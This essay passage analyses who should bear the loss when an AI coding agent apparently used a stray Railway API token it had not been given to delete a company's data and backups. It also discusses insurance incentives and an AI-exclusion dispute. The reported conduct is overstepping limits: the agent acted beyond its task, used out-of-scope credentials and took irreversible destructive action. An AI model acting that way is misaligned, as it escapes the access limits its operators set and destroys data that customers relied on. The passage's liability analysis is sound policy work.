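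A deployer can also buy insurance, but this may make it less careful. In the basic example, the expected loss is $50,000 with broad access and $5,000 with narrow access. If an insurer charges the same premium for both, an insured deployer has no reason to narrow access and give up $5,000 of useful work. A $6,000 discount for narrow access would change its decision, and the insurer could afford a much larger discount. An insurer can inspect permissions and backups before it sells a policy, while a court rules only after a loss, so insurers may do more than courts to encourage deployers to restrict access.

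Agents are harder to insure than buildings because their failures can coincide. If 500 insured companies run the same model, one bad update could lead to claims from many of them in the same week, whereas a fire in one warehouse rarely spreads to the insurer's other customers. An insurer might respond by limiting its total payout or by excluding losses caused by AI. A deployer with such an exclusion and a contract like Anthropic's would bear almost the whole loss.

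An AI exclusion would also lead to disputes about what caused a loss. A deployer whose policy excluded AI would want to blame badly configured access, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, while its insurer would want to blame the agent. If the loss required both excessive permissions and a bad choice by the agent, whether the insurer paid would depend on how the policy treats losses with more than one cause. A deployer should settle that wording before relying on the policy.

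### Who could have prevented the PocketOS loss?

At least four companies could have prevented or limited the PocketOS loss. Comparing them shows whose precautions would have been cheapest and most certain to work, but it can't establish who is legally liable.

| Company | Available precautions | Relevant knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model not to use credentials from outside its task | Its tests had found the model sometimes using other people's tokens |
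| Cursor (agent product) | Check for unfamiliar credentials and destructive requests | What its guardrails could detect |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Keep the token away from the agent and a recent backup elsewhere | How much its customers relied on the data |
| Railway (host) | Delay API deletions, store backups separately and offer narrower tokens | How its tokens, deletions and backups worked |

The best precautions available were an outside backup for PocketOS and a 48-hour delay for Railway, because both were cheap and very likely to work. Railway could also protect all its customers with one change, while each customer has to arrange its own backup.

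The delay would have made the backup unnecessary that Friday, but both were worth having because the delay doesn't cover wiped volumes. Bengio and colleagues also recommend that hosts tie credentials to the environment where they are meant to work. With that in place, the agent could have found the stray token but not used it.

On these grounds, PocketOS and Railway should probably bear most of the loss between them. There is a good case for giving Railway the larger share, because it designed the system in which one request removed both the data and the backups, and it could foresee that some customers would misunderstand their tokens. But Railway had documented these risks, and only PocketOS could decide where to leave the token.

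Cursor's share is harder to judge without knowing how Crane had set up its guardrails. Zhang and Xu's scheme would probably put Cursor first, because its agent acted outside the task and it had advertised protection against destructive actions. Bengio and colleagues also assign checks before tool use to the agent developer. But such a check could easily have missed this deletion, so it was a less certain precaution than a delay or a backup.

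Anthropic was the company best placed to change the model's tendency to use credentials it had not received for the task. Its test results count against it under Kolt's information test, and it is presumably better able to pay than PocketOS. Still, training would only have made the deletion less likely, and Anthropic had no control over the token or the backups. A small share seems right for this loss, but small shares can add up for a company with many customers. If Anthropic paid 10% of a $500,000 loss at each of 20 companies, it would owe $1 million, enough to pay for the improvement in the earlier example.

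The car rental firms and their drivers could have done very little, so by any of these tests they should bear none of the loss. But they bore some of it that weekend, along with PocketOS.

PocketOS may not be able to pass on much of its share of the loss either. It used Claude through Cursor, so it may have no contract with Anthropic for this work. If its contracts with Cursor and Railway contain limits like those in Anthropic's terms, PocketOS will bear nearly all of its lost time and business.

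Railway added the delay without a court order, after Crane's complaint spread widely. Bad publicity can evidently substitute in part for liability when customers can see what a company should fix. It is likely to work less well on model developers, because customers can't easily check whether a new model makes fewer destructive errors, whereas they can check whether a host delays deletions.
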